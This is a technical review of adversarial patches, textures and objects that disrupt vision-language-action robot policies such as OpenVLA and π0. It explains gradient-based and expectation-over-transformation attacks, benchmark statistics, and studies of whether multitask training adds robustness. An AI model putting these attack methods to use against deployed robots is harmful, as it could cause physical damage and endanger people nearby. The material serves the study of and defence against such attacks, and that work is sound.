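# Adversarial objects and visual cues against multitask robot manipulation policies

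## How a multitask robot policy sees and acts, and what an adversarial object is

A multitask manipulation policy is a single neural network that controls a robot arm on many tasks. It takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movement commands for the arm and its gripper. Many of these policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models. Their developers start from a vision-language model, which has learned from large collections of images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person controlling them.

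An adversarial object is an item whose appearance has been computed to cause a neural network to make mistakes when the item is in view. To a person it may look like a plate with a strange print. Researchers first made such objects to get image classifiers to output wrong labels, but when the network controls a robot, its mistakes become wrong movements. Since a multitask policy uses the same network for every task, one patterned plate left on a kitchen counter could in principle disrupt everything the robot does there.

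### From camera image to movement

Suppose a robot arm stands at a table with a bowl, a plate and a few other objects, and the instruction is "put the bowl on the plate". *OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a seven-billion-parameter model of the same name, trained on 970,000 robot episodes. At each control step, the model takes one picture from a fixed camera, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels. Two image encoders divide the picture into small squares and turn each square into a list of numbers. A small network converts these lists into a form that a language model, Llama 2, can process along with the instruction. Llama 2 then outputs symbols one at a time, as it does when generating text, but here the symbols stand for movements.

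These symbols are action tokens. OpenVLA outputs seven per step, which *SCALE* (2026) lists as three for the gripper's change in position (x, y, z), three for its rotation (roll, pitch, yaw) and one for opening or closing it. For each dimension, Kim and colleagues divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. Leaving out the extremes keeps a few unusually large movements from making the bins wider. If the vertical commands run from −1 to 1, each bin is about 0.008 wide, and bin 200 means a fairly strong upward movement. The model produces the tokens in order, so an error in one can change those after it. The whole cycle runs about six times a second on a consumer graphics card.

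The company Physical Intelligence chose a different output for its π models. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) gives the network two or three camera images, the instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints. The joint angles give the arm's position, but the network has to work out the bowl's position from the images. The network then uses flow matching to generate a block of 50 consecutive actions with continuous values.

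In training, flow matching mixes a demonstrated block of actions A with a block of random noise ε as τA + (1 − τ)ε, where τ lies between 0 and 1. From this mixture, the network learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated movement. (The paper prints this difference with the opposite sign, which is inconsistent with its rule for generating actions.) At run time, the network starts from pure noise, predicts a direction, moves the block a tenth of the way along it, and repeats this ten times. The robot then executes the first 16 or 25 of the 50 actions, depending on the hardware, which takes 0.8 or 0.5 seconds respectively, before it processes a new image.

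π0.5, the successor that Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe, first writes a short subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then generates the action block for that subtask. Its developers used discrete action tokens in the first stage of training and added flow matching in the second, so the two kinds of output can meet in one model.

When a token policy always picks the most probable bin, an attacker's change to the image doesn't alter the command until it makes another bin the most probable, and then the command jumps. A flow-matching policy outputs continuous values, which a visual pattern can shift gradually.

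### Errors in a closed loop

A robot policy works in a closed loop, unlike a classifier, which only labels a picture. Each action moves the arm, the arm appears in the next image, and the policy uses that image to choose its next action. If the gripper stops three centimetres too far to the left of the bowl, the policy has to act from a view that may be rare in its training data. Black and colleagues note in the π0 paper that clean demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a policy learns little from them about how to recover. This is one reason they also train on large amounts of less polished data.

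In such a loop, a steady disturbance causes a larger error than a random one of the same typical size. If a policy corrects a tenth of its height error at every step while a disturbance pushes the gripper up by 1 mm per step, the error settles at 10 mm, where the correction equals the push. If the push instead varies randomly between up and down, the error has a standard deviation of about 2.3 mm. An adversarial pattern stays in view for much of an episode and may push the gripper the same way each time, so it resembles the steady disturbance. Real policies do not correct by a fixed fraction, and they may stop correcting altogether once the view no longer resembles the demonstrations. The same 1 mm push would then keep increasing the error, by 2 cm per second at 20 steps per second.

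How often a policy gets a new image affects its success rate even without an attack. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, ran π0.5 on ten simulated pick-and-place tasks. It succeeded in 85.7% of attempts when it executed all 50 actions of a block before the next image, and in 98.2% when it executed ten. In a second simulator, however, every configuration they tried did worst at its shortest interval between images. Two attack studies that use the same model with different intervals are therefore testing slightly different policies.

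### What makes an input adversarial

An adversarial input is the solution of an optimisation problem. In the standard version for image classifiers, the attacker has an image x and wants the classifier to output a wrong class y\*. The attacker searches for a changed image x′ that

maximises log P(y\* | x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ < ε,

where P is the probability that the classifier gives to the class, and ε limits how far x′ may depart from x. The search uses the gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for every pixel, how the objective changes if that pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. The attacker moves all pixels a little in the favourable direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

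A robot policy outputs an action instead of a class. A targeted attack pushes the output towards a movement the attacker chose, such as "up". If the policy uses action tokens, the attack raises the probability of the token for "up". If it uses flow matching, the attack brings the predicted direction closer to the one that leads from noise to an upward movement. An untargeted attack only tries to push the output away from the correct action.

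Attackers can alter the images a policy receives in different ways. Image noise changes pixels after the camera has taken the picture, usually by amounts too small to notice, so the attacker needs access to the robot's software. An adversarial patch is a flat pattern that the attacker prints and places in the scene, or pastes into the image in a simulation. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, put a small colourful patch in the camera's view. An adversarial texture covers the surface of a three-dimensional object without changing its shape. The object is often one that the task needs, such as a plate. The texture turns and shrinks in the image as the object does, and the gripper may hide part of it.

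The attacker can also add an object that has no part in the task. This requires the least access, since someone only has to put the object down, but it makes the cause of a failure harder to identify. An extra object can block the arm or hide the target object, and some policies fail in clutter anyway. To show that the computed pattern causes the failure, an experiment must also test a plain object of the same shape in the same place. Experiments with repainted objects need a similar comparison with a random pattern.

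The other part of a threat model is what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access has the policy's parameters and can therefore compute its gradients. This is a realistic assumption for robots that run public models, because anyone can download the parameters of a model like OpenVLA. An attacker with black-box access can at most send inputs to the policy and observe what it does. They can search by trial and error, or compute a pattern on a public model and hope that it transfers to the private one. A policy that a company has fine-tuned from a public model on its own data falls somewhere between the two cases, because the attacker can get the original model, which is closely related to the target.

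### From pixels to a printed surface

The methods for making adversarial objects come from image recognition. By 2016 researchers had shown that an adversarial image could still work after being printed and photographed with a phone, as long as the phone faced the page nearly straight on. In tests the following year, such images often stopped working when the angle or distance changed, and some researchers concluded that they posed little threat to real systems.

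Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* by including changes of view in the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation, draws a random transformation t at every step, such as a rotation, a new distance or different lighting. It maximises the average of log P(y\* | t(x′)) over many draws, minus a penalty for visible change. A pattern that works from only one angle scores badly on this average. The pattern generally has to be more visible to work across a wider range of transformations.

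For a solid object, the transformation includes rendering, the computation that turns a shape and its surface colours into a picture. The attacker wants to change the surface, but the classifier's gradient is for the picture's pixels, so differentiable rendering is used to convert it into a gradient for the surface. In the simple version that Athalye and colleagues used, the picture for a given pose is Mx + b, where x is the list of surface colours, M records which points of the surface appear in which pixels, and b is the background. If g is the gradient for the pixels, the gradient for the surface is Mᵀg, which combines, for each surface point, the gradients of the pixels in which it appears. Points on the far side receive no gradient in that pose, but they can in poses where they are visible.

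The team computed textures for ten digital objects with 20 target classes each. Across random poses, the classifier gave the attacker's target class 83.4% of the time on average. The team then added camera noise and printing errors to the random transformations, printed a turtle and a baseball in colour, and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball as an espresso in 59. A year later, *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) used a renderer that also supplied gradients for lighting and object shape, so an attacker could optimise those too.

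With a robot, unlike the turtle, the arm moves through the picture, the instruction changes, and the correct action differs from moment to moment. An attacker can average over these changes too, and over different tasks, as *UniTexture* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does. However, a pattern that works well on average may still have no effect on some tasks. And when the attacker optimises on single recorded images, as is common, the gradient runs from the predicted action back to the surface and contains no information about how the episode ends. Only a full run can show whether a shifted action makes the robot drop the bowl.

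### LIBERO and the meaning of a success rate

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for studying how robots learn one task after another (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). It has 130 tasks, with 50 human demonstrations for each. Work on VLA models mostly uses four suites of ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the task is always to put a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls, and the robot can only tell which one the instruction means by its location. LIBERO-Object varies the item to pick up. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout fixed but varies the goal, and LIBERO-Long has longer tasks. The simulator ends an episode as a success when a logical condition, such as On(bowl, plate), is met.

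The success rate is the share of attempts that end this way. It counts a bowl placed just beside the plate and an arm that slams into the table as the same failure, so it measures disruption but gives little information about danger. A policy described as "multitask" can also be specialised in a narrow set of tasks. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenVLA for each suite, so each copy's final training covered only ten closely related tasks.

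Scores on LIBERO without an attack are now close to the maximum. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists results between 97.1% and 98.6% for four recent models. But LIBERO starts each task from 50 fixed arrangements, and Ide and colleagues found that in LIBERO-Object the target object is always within five millimetres of its position in the training demonstrations. When they moved it by 4 to 12 centimetres, to places where a separate model still usually succeeded, π0.5 scored 89.5% and another model, X-VLA, only 22.1%. Both had scored about 98% on the standard arrangements. A near-perfect score therefore does not show that a policy can handle even harmless changes. Attack results are limited in the same way, because a pattern that works on LIBERO has been tested on only a small set of object positions.

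Chance also makes a measured success rate uncertain. For n independent attempts with success rate p, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to either side. With 100 attempts, this is 10 percentage points when the rate is near 50% and 6 points when it is near 90%, the same figures that *RoboLab* (2026) gives for its benchmark. With ten attempts, which is common for a single task, it is about 30 points when the rate is near 50%. If each condition has 100 attempts, a fall from 90% to 50% is far larger than chance would plausibly produce, but chance could explain a difference between 55% and 45%. To detect a true difference between 60% and 70% four times out of five, an experiment needs about 350 attempts per condition.

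The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of changes to the robot's set-up, the interval for one success rate ran from 76.5% to 76.9% when the analysis treated all 168,000 episodes as independent. With the task as the unit, it ran from 74.2% to 78.9%, about twelve times wider. The correction is much smaller with ten attempts per task, but it grows if an attack causes failures on some tasks and not on others. If every task either always fails or always succeeds, 100 attempts on ten tasks give no more information about tasks in general than ten attempts, one on each. Experimenters can regain some precision by running the clean and the attacked policy from the same starting arrangements, so that differences in difficulty cancel.

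The same logic applies to adversarial patterns. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) argues that support for claims about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, however many times the robot tries each one. An experiment with hundreds of attempts on two optimised textures measures the effect of those two precisely but doesn't show how well a third would work.

### One network, many tasks

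Training on many tasks could give a policy some protection against adversarial patterns, or it could leave every task vulnerable to the same one. Different tasks call for different movements in response to the same plate, so a pattern that misleads the policy on one task might have no effect on another, or even help. If so, the gradients would partly cancel when an attacker optimizes a single pattern for all the tasks, and the variety in training would offer some protection. However, the tasks share the image encoders and much of the rest of the network. If they also rely on the same visual features to locate objects, a single pattern that corrupts those features would harm every task.

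These expectations concern two properties that experiments can measure separately. The first is whether a policy trained on many tasks is harder to disrupt on any given task than a policy trained on few. The second is whether one fixed pattern can disrupt many of a policy's tasks. A policy could do well on the first and badly on the second, for example if disruptive patterns are hard to find but work on every task once found.

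## Theory and image-recognition experiments on whether more tasks bring robustness

From 2020 on, computer vision researchers trained networks that produce several outputs from one image, such as a depth map and a label for every pixel, and tested whether the extra outputs made the networks harder to attack. None of these studies involves a robot that acts.

In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks partly because they learn too few tasks. They supported this with a theorem and two sets of experiments.

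### The gradient-averaging argument

The networks that Mao and colleagues analyze have a shared backbone, which turns the image into features, and a separate decoder for each task. Each task has a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. The attacker wants to raise the average loss over M tasks while changing the image by at most a small amount ε. For a very small change, the largest possible increase is ε times the length of the gradient of the average loss, so an attacker can do less with the same change when the gradient is shorter. This measure of vulnerability comes from *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018).

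The gradient of the average loss is the average of the tasks' gradients. If rᵢ is the gradient for task i, the squared length of this average is

‖(r₁ + … + r_M)/M‖² = (1/M²) × (Σᵢ ‖rᵢ‖² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ rᵢ·rⱼ).

Suppose that every gradient has the same mean squared length σ², and that the product rᵢ·rⱼ averages ρσ² for every pair of tasks. The correlation ρ is then 1 if all gradients are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The first sum has M terms and the second has M(M − 1), so the mean squared length is

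σ² × (1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M.

With ten tasks, the squared length is 0.1 times its single-task value if ρ = 0, 0.55 times if ρ = 0.5, and unchanged if ρ = 1. The possible damage scales with the length itself, so its factors are about 0.32, 0.74 and 1. If the gradients are correlated, adding tasks soon stops helping. At ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of tasks would only halve the squared length.

These factors describe the damage per task. With ten unrelated gradients of equal length, an attack along the average gradient raises each task's loss by 0.32 times as much as an attack on that task alone. The total over the ten tasks is still 3.2 times the damage of a single-task attack. If 0.32 of the full effect is enough to ruin an output, the attack ruins all ten.

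The theorem concerns the second property, whether one change can disrupt many tasks. It takes the gradients as given and compares attacks on few outputs with attacks on many. It does not cover whether training on extra tasks shortens the gradient of each single task, which Mao and colleagues could examine only by experiment.

### The experiments of 2020

Mao and colleagues used two image collections. On Cityscapes, which contains photographs of city streets, they trained networks on up to three tasks: semantic segmentation (assigning each pixel to a class such as "road"), depth estimation and reconstruction of the input image. From Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes, they took eleven tasks, including surface orientation, edges and keypoints. Their attacks could change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, set between 1 and 16 of 255 brightness levels. The main attack was projected gradient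 descent (PGD), a standard form of the stepwise gradient search used against classifiers.

When the attack targeted all tasks at once, the average gradient generally became shorter as the number of tasks grew, as the formula predicts. Depth estimation was the exception, which Mao and colleagues attribute to the large range of its output values. On Cityscapes, adding tasks had a modest effect on the outputs. The single-task segmentation network scored 44.8 on clean images and 15.8 under attack, on a scale where 100 means perfect overlap with the true regions. The three-task network scored 16.4 under attack. The depth error under attack fell from 6.8 to 5.8, compared with 1.8 on clean images. The largest gains in the paper are 7 points for segmentation and a 60% lower error on another task.

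This comparison favours the multitask network, because its attacker must divide the permitted change between several outputs, while the single-task network's attacker can use it all on one. Mao and colleagues therefore also attacked one main task alone, so that only the training differed. On Cityscapes, the segmentation score under the strongest attack, Houdini, rose from 5.0 to 6.2 at best. On Taskonomy, they trained 110 networks, each on a main task and one auxiliary task. Of these, 90 did better under attack than a network trained on the main task alone. The mean relative gain across all 110 was 10.2%.

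This is the paper's best evidence that training on more tasks protects each one, but the procedure somewhat inflates the result. For every pair, the team tried two weights for the auxiliary task's loss and kept the one that gave the better result under attack. If auxiliary tasks had no effect and results varied only by chance, the better of two runs would still beat a single baseline run two times out of three, or in about 73 of 110 pairs. The observed 90 is clearly higher, but the 110 comparisons share eleven baselines, so one badly trained baseline would affect ten of them.

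Adversarial training (training on attacked images) had a much larger effect than adding a second task. It raised the single-task segmentation network's score under the Houdini attack from 5.0 to 17.1. Adding depth estimation as a second task during adversarial training raised the score to 19.5.

### A larger test with stronger attacks

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, tested both claims again using 935 combinations of the same eleven Taskonomy tasks. They weighted all tasks equally in training and set the standard limit at 8 brightness levels, whereas Mao and colleagues had used 4 for their 110 pairs. They also varied the limit, the size of the network and how they measured the change to the image.

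Extra tasks helped when Ghamizi and colleagues limited the l2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. Extra tasks did not reliably help when the limit was on the l∞ norm, the largest change to any pixel. Mao and colleagues had also used the l∞ norm, so the choice of norm can't fully explain the disagreement. Attack strength may matter more. Ghamizi and colleagues give the same limit, 8/255, for both norms, and on a 256 by 256 colour image an l∞ attack with that limit can make a change about 440 times larger in l2 terms. The l2 result may therefore confirm the argument only for extremely weak attacks, where a calculation from the gradient at one point should be most accurate.

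Larger networks did worse. With ResNet50 and ResNet152 encoders, 80% of the multitask networks were more vulnerable to attacks on one task than their single-task counterparts were.

The results for pairs of tasks depend heavily on the attack. Ghamizi and colleagues measured vulnerability as the increase in error divided by the clean error, so a value of 5 means the attack adds five times the clean error. They used PGD and then Auto-PGD, a stronger version that adapts its step size. The table gives the values for equally weighted networks when the attack targets only the task named in the first column.

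| Attacked task | PGD, trained alone | PGD, trained with one other task | Auto-PGD, trained alone | Auto-PGD, trained with one other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.82 | 0.86 to 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| Depth (z-buffer) | 5.61 | 5.28 to 6.88 | 23.88 | 13.50 to 24.98 |
| Depth (Euclidean) | 6.40 | 5.93 to 8.31 | 20.15 | 15.08 to 26.00 |
| Surface orientation | 10.82 | 7.43 to 9.48 | 19.02 | 12.99 to 17.76 |
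| Edge detection | 22.57 | 12.93 to 19.29 | 81.77 | 135.4 to 171.8 |

Under PGD, 11 of the 20 pairs were less vulnerable than the network trained on the attacked task alone. Ghamizi and colleagues write that single-task networks were never more vulnerable, but their figures contradict this. Every partner task made edge detection less vulnerable under PGD but more vulnerable under Auto-PGD, so the apparent protection only reflected a weak attack. All four partners made surface orientation less vulnerable under both attacks. One weakness of the measure is that a network with a lower clean error gets a worse ratio for the same error under attack.

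Their explanation is that some tasks are much more vulnerable than others, so the assumption of equal gradient lengths fails. If two tasks have unrelated gradients of lengths 1 and 3, the average gradient has length √(1² + 3²)/2 ≈ 1.58, so adding the second task to the attack raises the measured vulnerability from 1 to 1.58. Ghamizi and colleagues prove an upper bound on such increases that depends on the new task's gradient and the largest existing one, not on the number of tasks. The bound doesn't show that vulnerability will rise, but in their experiments it often did as they added tasks to the attack, mainly when they added segmentation.

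They then tried to restore the benefit by giving dominant tasks less weight in training. With segmentation as the partner task, the vulnerability of z-buffer depth under PGD fell from 5.74 to 1.25. Under Auto-PGD, however, it rose from 17.17 with equal weights to 18.27 with the adjusted ones. The adjustment had made the gradient less useful to a simple attack without eliminating the images that mislead the network, an effect known as gradient masking.

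The choice of partner task still made a difference. A defender can search for good partners with fairly little compute by testing task pairs on a small model, since their vulnerability on ResNet18 had a correlation of 0.94 with their vulnerability on the larger ResNet50. Ghamizi and colleagues accordingly present their work as toning down the 2020 claim rather than rejecting it entirely.

### Later theory and replications

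Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) go further in *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, describing the 2020 conclusion as overturned. Their attack, built for networks with unequal gradients, divides each task's gradient by that task's current loss before adding the gradients, so that a task with a large loss doesn't determine the whole direction. They tested it on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes with three tasks. For a network that shares its whole backbone, performance dropped by an average of 67% with the plain sum of gradients and 109% with the balanced one. (The drop can exceed 100% because errors can more than double.) An attack on depth alone caused an even larger average drop, 134%, so a large average does not mean that every output failed.

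Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the backbone the tasks shared. On NYUv2, the average drop under the balanced attack was 88% for three separate networks and 109% for the fully shared one, so they concluded that sharing increases vulnerability. On five Taskonomy tasks, however, the drop was larger for separate networks (270%) than for the shared one (193%). Their evidence that sharing helps an attack spread is more consistent. They measured spread by dividing the average damage to the other tasks by the damage to the attacked task. Between separate networks and a fully shared backbone, this ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.46 for attacks on segmentation and from 0.17 to 0.53 for attacks on surface orientation, but only from 0.10 to 0.15 for attacks on depth.

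Researchers disagree about the main obstacle for an attacker with several targets. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) measured the gradients of several attacked models and found that the main obstacle was one gradient dominating the others, while conflict between their directions mattered little. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) studied CLIP, a model that links images and text, and networks derived from it for other tasks. Adversarial images transferred poorly between tasks, partly because the gradients conflicted. An attack that treated the tasks' gradients separately before combining them transferred better.

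Later theory links the benefit of many tasks to adversarial training. *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations* (2021) proves for simple linear models that adversarial training on diverse tasks can produce shared features that work better on a new task. In *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* (2024), Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues bound the error under attack when such features are used for a new task. They conclude that adversarial training on diverse tasks helps when data for the new task are scarce. Neither result implies that ordinary training on more tasks would have the same benefit.

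In *GAT*, Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added auxiliary tasks to adversarial training. On chest X-rays, the method raised the AUC under attack from 50%, which is chance level, to 83%. AUC measures how well a classifier separates sick from healthy cases.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still accepts the original claim that multitask learning improves robustness, describing the positive effects as "quite well-explored".

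### From separate outputs to instructions

In most of these studies, each task has its own output. The network computes depth, edges and segmentation from the same image at the same time, with a decoder for each. In a robot policy, the tasks are instructions that share one action output, and the robot follows only one at a time.

The algebra of averaging still applies when an attacker wants a single texture for a plate that stands on the table in each of M tasks. Each task's gradient for the plate's surface colours, averaged over many camera images, replaces rᵢ, and ρ is the typical correlation between these gradients. If ρ is high, the colour changes that disrupt "put the bowl on the plate" also disrupt "open the drawer". If it is close to zero, disrupting the two tasks requires unrelated changes, and if it is negative, a change that harms one tends to help the other.

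A high ρ is plausible, because a targeted attack can aim for the same movement in every task. But a robot's camera images differ from task to task, while an image network performs all its tasks on the same picture. The shared texture of Dai and colleagues still worked in simulation, which suggests that the tasks have enough in common for an attacker to exploit.

Among image models, the closest parallel to a multitask robot policy is a vision-language model that answers different questions about one picture, since it also has a single output and the text determines the task. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024) examined whether one altered image could mislead such models regardless of the question. Simple attacks had limited transfer between questions, but a method designed to work across questions did significantly better. Varied instructions may therefore stop an attacker who optimises for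 one instruction, but not one who optimises for many.

The assumption of equal gradient lengths is doubtful for robots. A plate that the gripper must reach for probably affects the actions far more than the same plate in a corner, so a texture computed from the plain average could work mainly on the tasks where the plate matters most.

The assumption of a very small change fails because an attacker can make an adversarial texture as colourful as they like. Even if the formula held for larger changes, the attacker could make up for the averaging with a stronger pattern. With ten tasks, the pattern would have to be √10 ≈ 3.2 times as strong if ρ = 0, but only 1.35 times as strong if ρ = 0.5. Real networks are not linear over such large changes, so the gradients at the original texture don't show whether a very different texture could disrupt every task.

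Success also means something different when the target is a robot policy. Mao and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that could still avoid an accident if an attack spoiled its object classification but left its depth estimate intact. A robot policy with one action output has no second output to rely on. The attacker also doesn't need all ten tasks to fail, since a plate that makes seven fail is already a serious problem. Because errors can accumulate in a closed loop, a third of the full effect on each action may be enough to make an episode fail.

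Testing the other property, whether training on many tasks protects each one, requires a comparison like the 110 pairs of Mao and colleagues. Researchers would train one policy on a single task and another on many, then attack both equally strongly on the task they share. The edge-detection results show that a weak attack could lead to the wrong conclusion. Robot results would also be harder to interpret than those from Taskonomy, where an extra task adds new labels to the same images. A robot's extra tasks come with new demonstrations, often with new objects and scenes, so if the policy trained on more tasks were harder to disrupt, the cause could be the greater variety of images it had seen.

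## Robot studies of diverse training under ordinary visual changes

Most robot studies that compare narrowly and broadly trained policies test them under ordinary changes, such as different lighting, a new tabletop or extra objects, rather than changes designed to cause failures. Broad training usually helps in these tests, but the studies rarely separate the effect of the number of tasks from the effects of the amount and variety of data.

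### The large behavior model trials

Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute ran the most careful of these comparisons in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. They use "large behavior model" to mean a policy trained on demonstrations of many manipulation tasks. Their model controls two arms, takes up to six camera images and an instruction, and generates actions by diffusion, a method closely related to flow matching. They trained it on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. They recorded 545 of these hours themselves, covering 532 tasks, and took the rest from public datasets.

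The team compared this multitask model with single-task policies that had the same network design but were each trained from scratch on one task. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the multitask model on each test task. They ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation, with 50 real or about 200 simulated trials for each combination of task, policy and condition. In the real trials, the evaluators did not know which policy was controlling the robot. The policies ran in random order, and an overlay on the camera picture helped the evaluators restore the same starting arrangement for each policy.

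In simulation, the changed condition combined new lighting, unfamiliar surroundings and altered camera parameters. Some scenes also had new colours and textures on the table or objects, or extra objects. On real robots, the team either moved the task to a robot station where none of the task's fine-tuning data had been collected, or replaced the objects with new ones and added clutter. Because the simulated changes were applied together, the results don't show how much a new texture alone harms performance.

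The table gives the number of simulated tasks on which each version of the model showed a statistically significant difference from the single-task policy. The broad training included all 16 tasks.

| Policy compared with the single-task policy | Usual conditions: better / no clear difference / worse | Changed conditions: better / no clear difference / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Multitask model, fine-tuned on the task | 3 / 12 / 1 | 10 / 5 / 1 |
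| Multitask model without fine-tuning | 3 / 9 / 4 | 4 / 10 / 2 |

The fine-tuned copies also did better on average. In simulation, their lead grew under the changed conditions, so their performance dropped less than that of the single-task policies. The tests kept the error rate at 5% for each task but not across all 16, so one false difference in a column would be unsurprising, but ten are far too many to attribute to chance. On real robots, the fine-tuned copies were significantly better in two of three tasks under usual conditions and in two of five combinations of task and change.

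But fine-tuning makes each copy a specialist in one task. Before fine-tuning, the multitask model had no clear overall advantage over the single-task policies in simulation, and on real robots it did worse than they did under usual conditions and at unfamiliar stations. In a real-robot test of putting a kiwi in the centre of a table, the single-task policy succeeded in 44% of trials, the multitask model in 20% and its fine-tuned copy in 82%. The multitask model often handled the wrong object, and the team suspects that its small language encoder was partly responsible. A data-processing error in the broad training may also have hurt its performance. A corrected version did significantly better than the original on four of the 16 simulated tasks under changed conditions.

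These trials therefore support using broad training as a starting point for a specialist. They give much weaker support to the idea that a network that performs many tasks is more robust on each one. The statistics cover variation between trials but not between training runs, because repeating the training would have been very expensive.

To examine the effect of scale, Barreiros and colleagues repeated the broad training with a quarter, half or all of their own tasks, and then with public data added. They fine-tuned each model on 15% of the available demonstrations for five new tasks. Each increase in training data significantly raised the share of intermediate steps the robot completed. But removing tasks also removed their demonstrations and some of the visual variety, and the team ran this experiment only under usual conditions. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*,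 a follow-up by Lin, Arora and colleagues with 89 policies, found that adding vision-language data (images with text) or recordings from other kinds of robot improved results under changed conditions. Vision-language data contain no robot tasks, so some of the benefit of diverse data does not depend on the number of tasks.

### More visual variety with the same tasks

In the earlier *RoboAgent* project, Bharadhwaj, Vakil and colleagues (2023) collected 7,500 demonstrations of 38 kitchen tasks and trained one "universal" policy on all of them. To vary the training images, they used an image-generation model to repaint objects and backgrounds in the recordings without changing the tasks or the robot's movements.

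Training with the repainted images raised the universal policy's success rate by about 30% in relative terms when only object positions and lighting varied, and roughly doubled it when the test scenes had new backgrounds and distracting objects. On three tasks in an entirely new kitchen, the policy succeeded in 25% of attempts on average with the repainted images and in none without them. Training on 38 tasks was thus not enough for the new kitchen, and extra visual variety helped without further robot demonstrations.

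Bharadhwaj and colleagues also trained "activity" policies, each on the four or five tasks of a single activity such as making tea. An activity policy differs from a universal policy in the number of tasks, the number of demonstrations and the range of scenes, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

Their results on multitask training are mixed. They treated single-task policies as an approximate upper limit on a multitask policy's performance on each task, which implies that they expected sharing a network to reduce performance somewhat. Yet when they fine-tuned the universal policy on a new task, placing toast in a toaster oven, it did slightly better with new backgrounds and distractors than a policy trained on that task alone, though both had repainted images of the new task. This small advantage agrees with the later Toyota results, where broad training also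 helped most when followed by fine-tuning on the task.

### When the background reveals the task

A larger dataset can also make a policy depend more on irrelevant details. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot episodes, combines datasets that different laboratories recorded in their own rooms, with their own cameras and tasks. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that only 165 of the collection's roughly 182,000 task instructions occur in more than one dataset. A policy can therefore often infer the task from the room or camera angle, without using the instruction.

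In one simulated test, three policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel but picked up a coke can. The spoon and can tasks come from different sub-datasets. Xing and colleagues call this shortcut learning, meaning that a policy relies on task-irrelevant features that happened to occur with certain actions in training.

They measure the strength of a shortcut with mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let u be something that determines the correct action, such as the target's position, and v something irrelevant, such as the camera view. Dividing the mutual information by the average entropy of u and v gives a value between 0 and 1. For two equally large sub-datasets that have no positions or views in common, this value is

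4/(C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within each sub-dataset. With one position and one view per sub-dataset, C is 0 and the value is 1, so the view reveals the position completely. With four equally common positions and four equally common views in each, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and the value falls to 1/3.

This fall comes entirely from the division. In both cases the view reveals exactly one bit, which sub-dataset the image belongs to, but in the second case this only narrows the position down to four possibilities. The sub-datasets have to overlap to remove the cue. The paper's upper bound for overlapping sub-datasets reaches zero once they share all positions and views, but this is too low because the frequencies of those positions and views also matter. If a left-hand view and a left-hand position each make up 90% of one sub-dataset and 10% of the other,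 the view still reveals about 0.3 bits about the position.

Xing and colleagues then created such shortcuts on purpose in LIBERO-Spatial. They paired one range of camera angles with one set of bowl positions and a second range with a second set, then tested each policy with the pairings swapped. Widening the two ranges, or moving them closer together, made all three policies rely less on the camera angle, and their success rates in the swapped tests rose from zero. One of the policies was π0, whose extensive earlier training on robot data had not prevented the shortcut. Widening the ranges did not change the number of tasks or demonstrations, so that comparison isolates the effect of visual variety.

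More variety had the opposite effect when each task had its own camera view. When the team increased the number of views from two to ten in this way, the success rate of MiniVLA, a smaller model that outputs action tokens like OpenVLA, fell to zero in tests with unfamiliar pairings of task and view. The important factor is whether the same task appears with different views, which the number of views or scenes does not measure.

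The team also tested remedies on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of one instruction from the left camera and 20 of another from the right camera, then swapped the cameras. The robot succeeded in 20% of attempts. Adding demonstrations of a third object, recorded from both cameras, raised this to 75%. Generating artificial images of each demonstration from the other camera's position instead raised it to 55%. With ten attempts for each swapped condition, chance does not readily explain either gain, but it could explain the difference between the two remedies. Both remedies linked the cameras, but the third object also added a task and more demonstrations.

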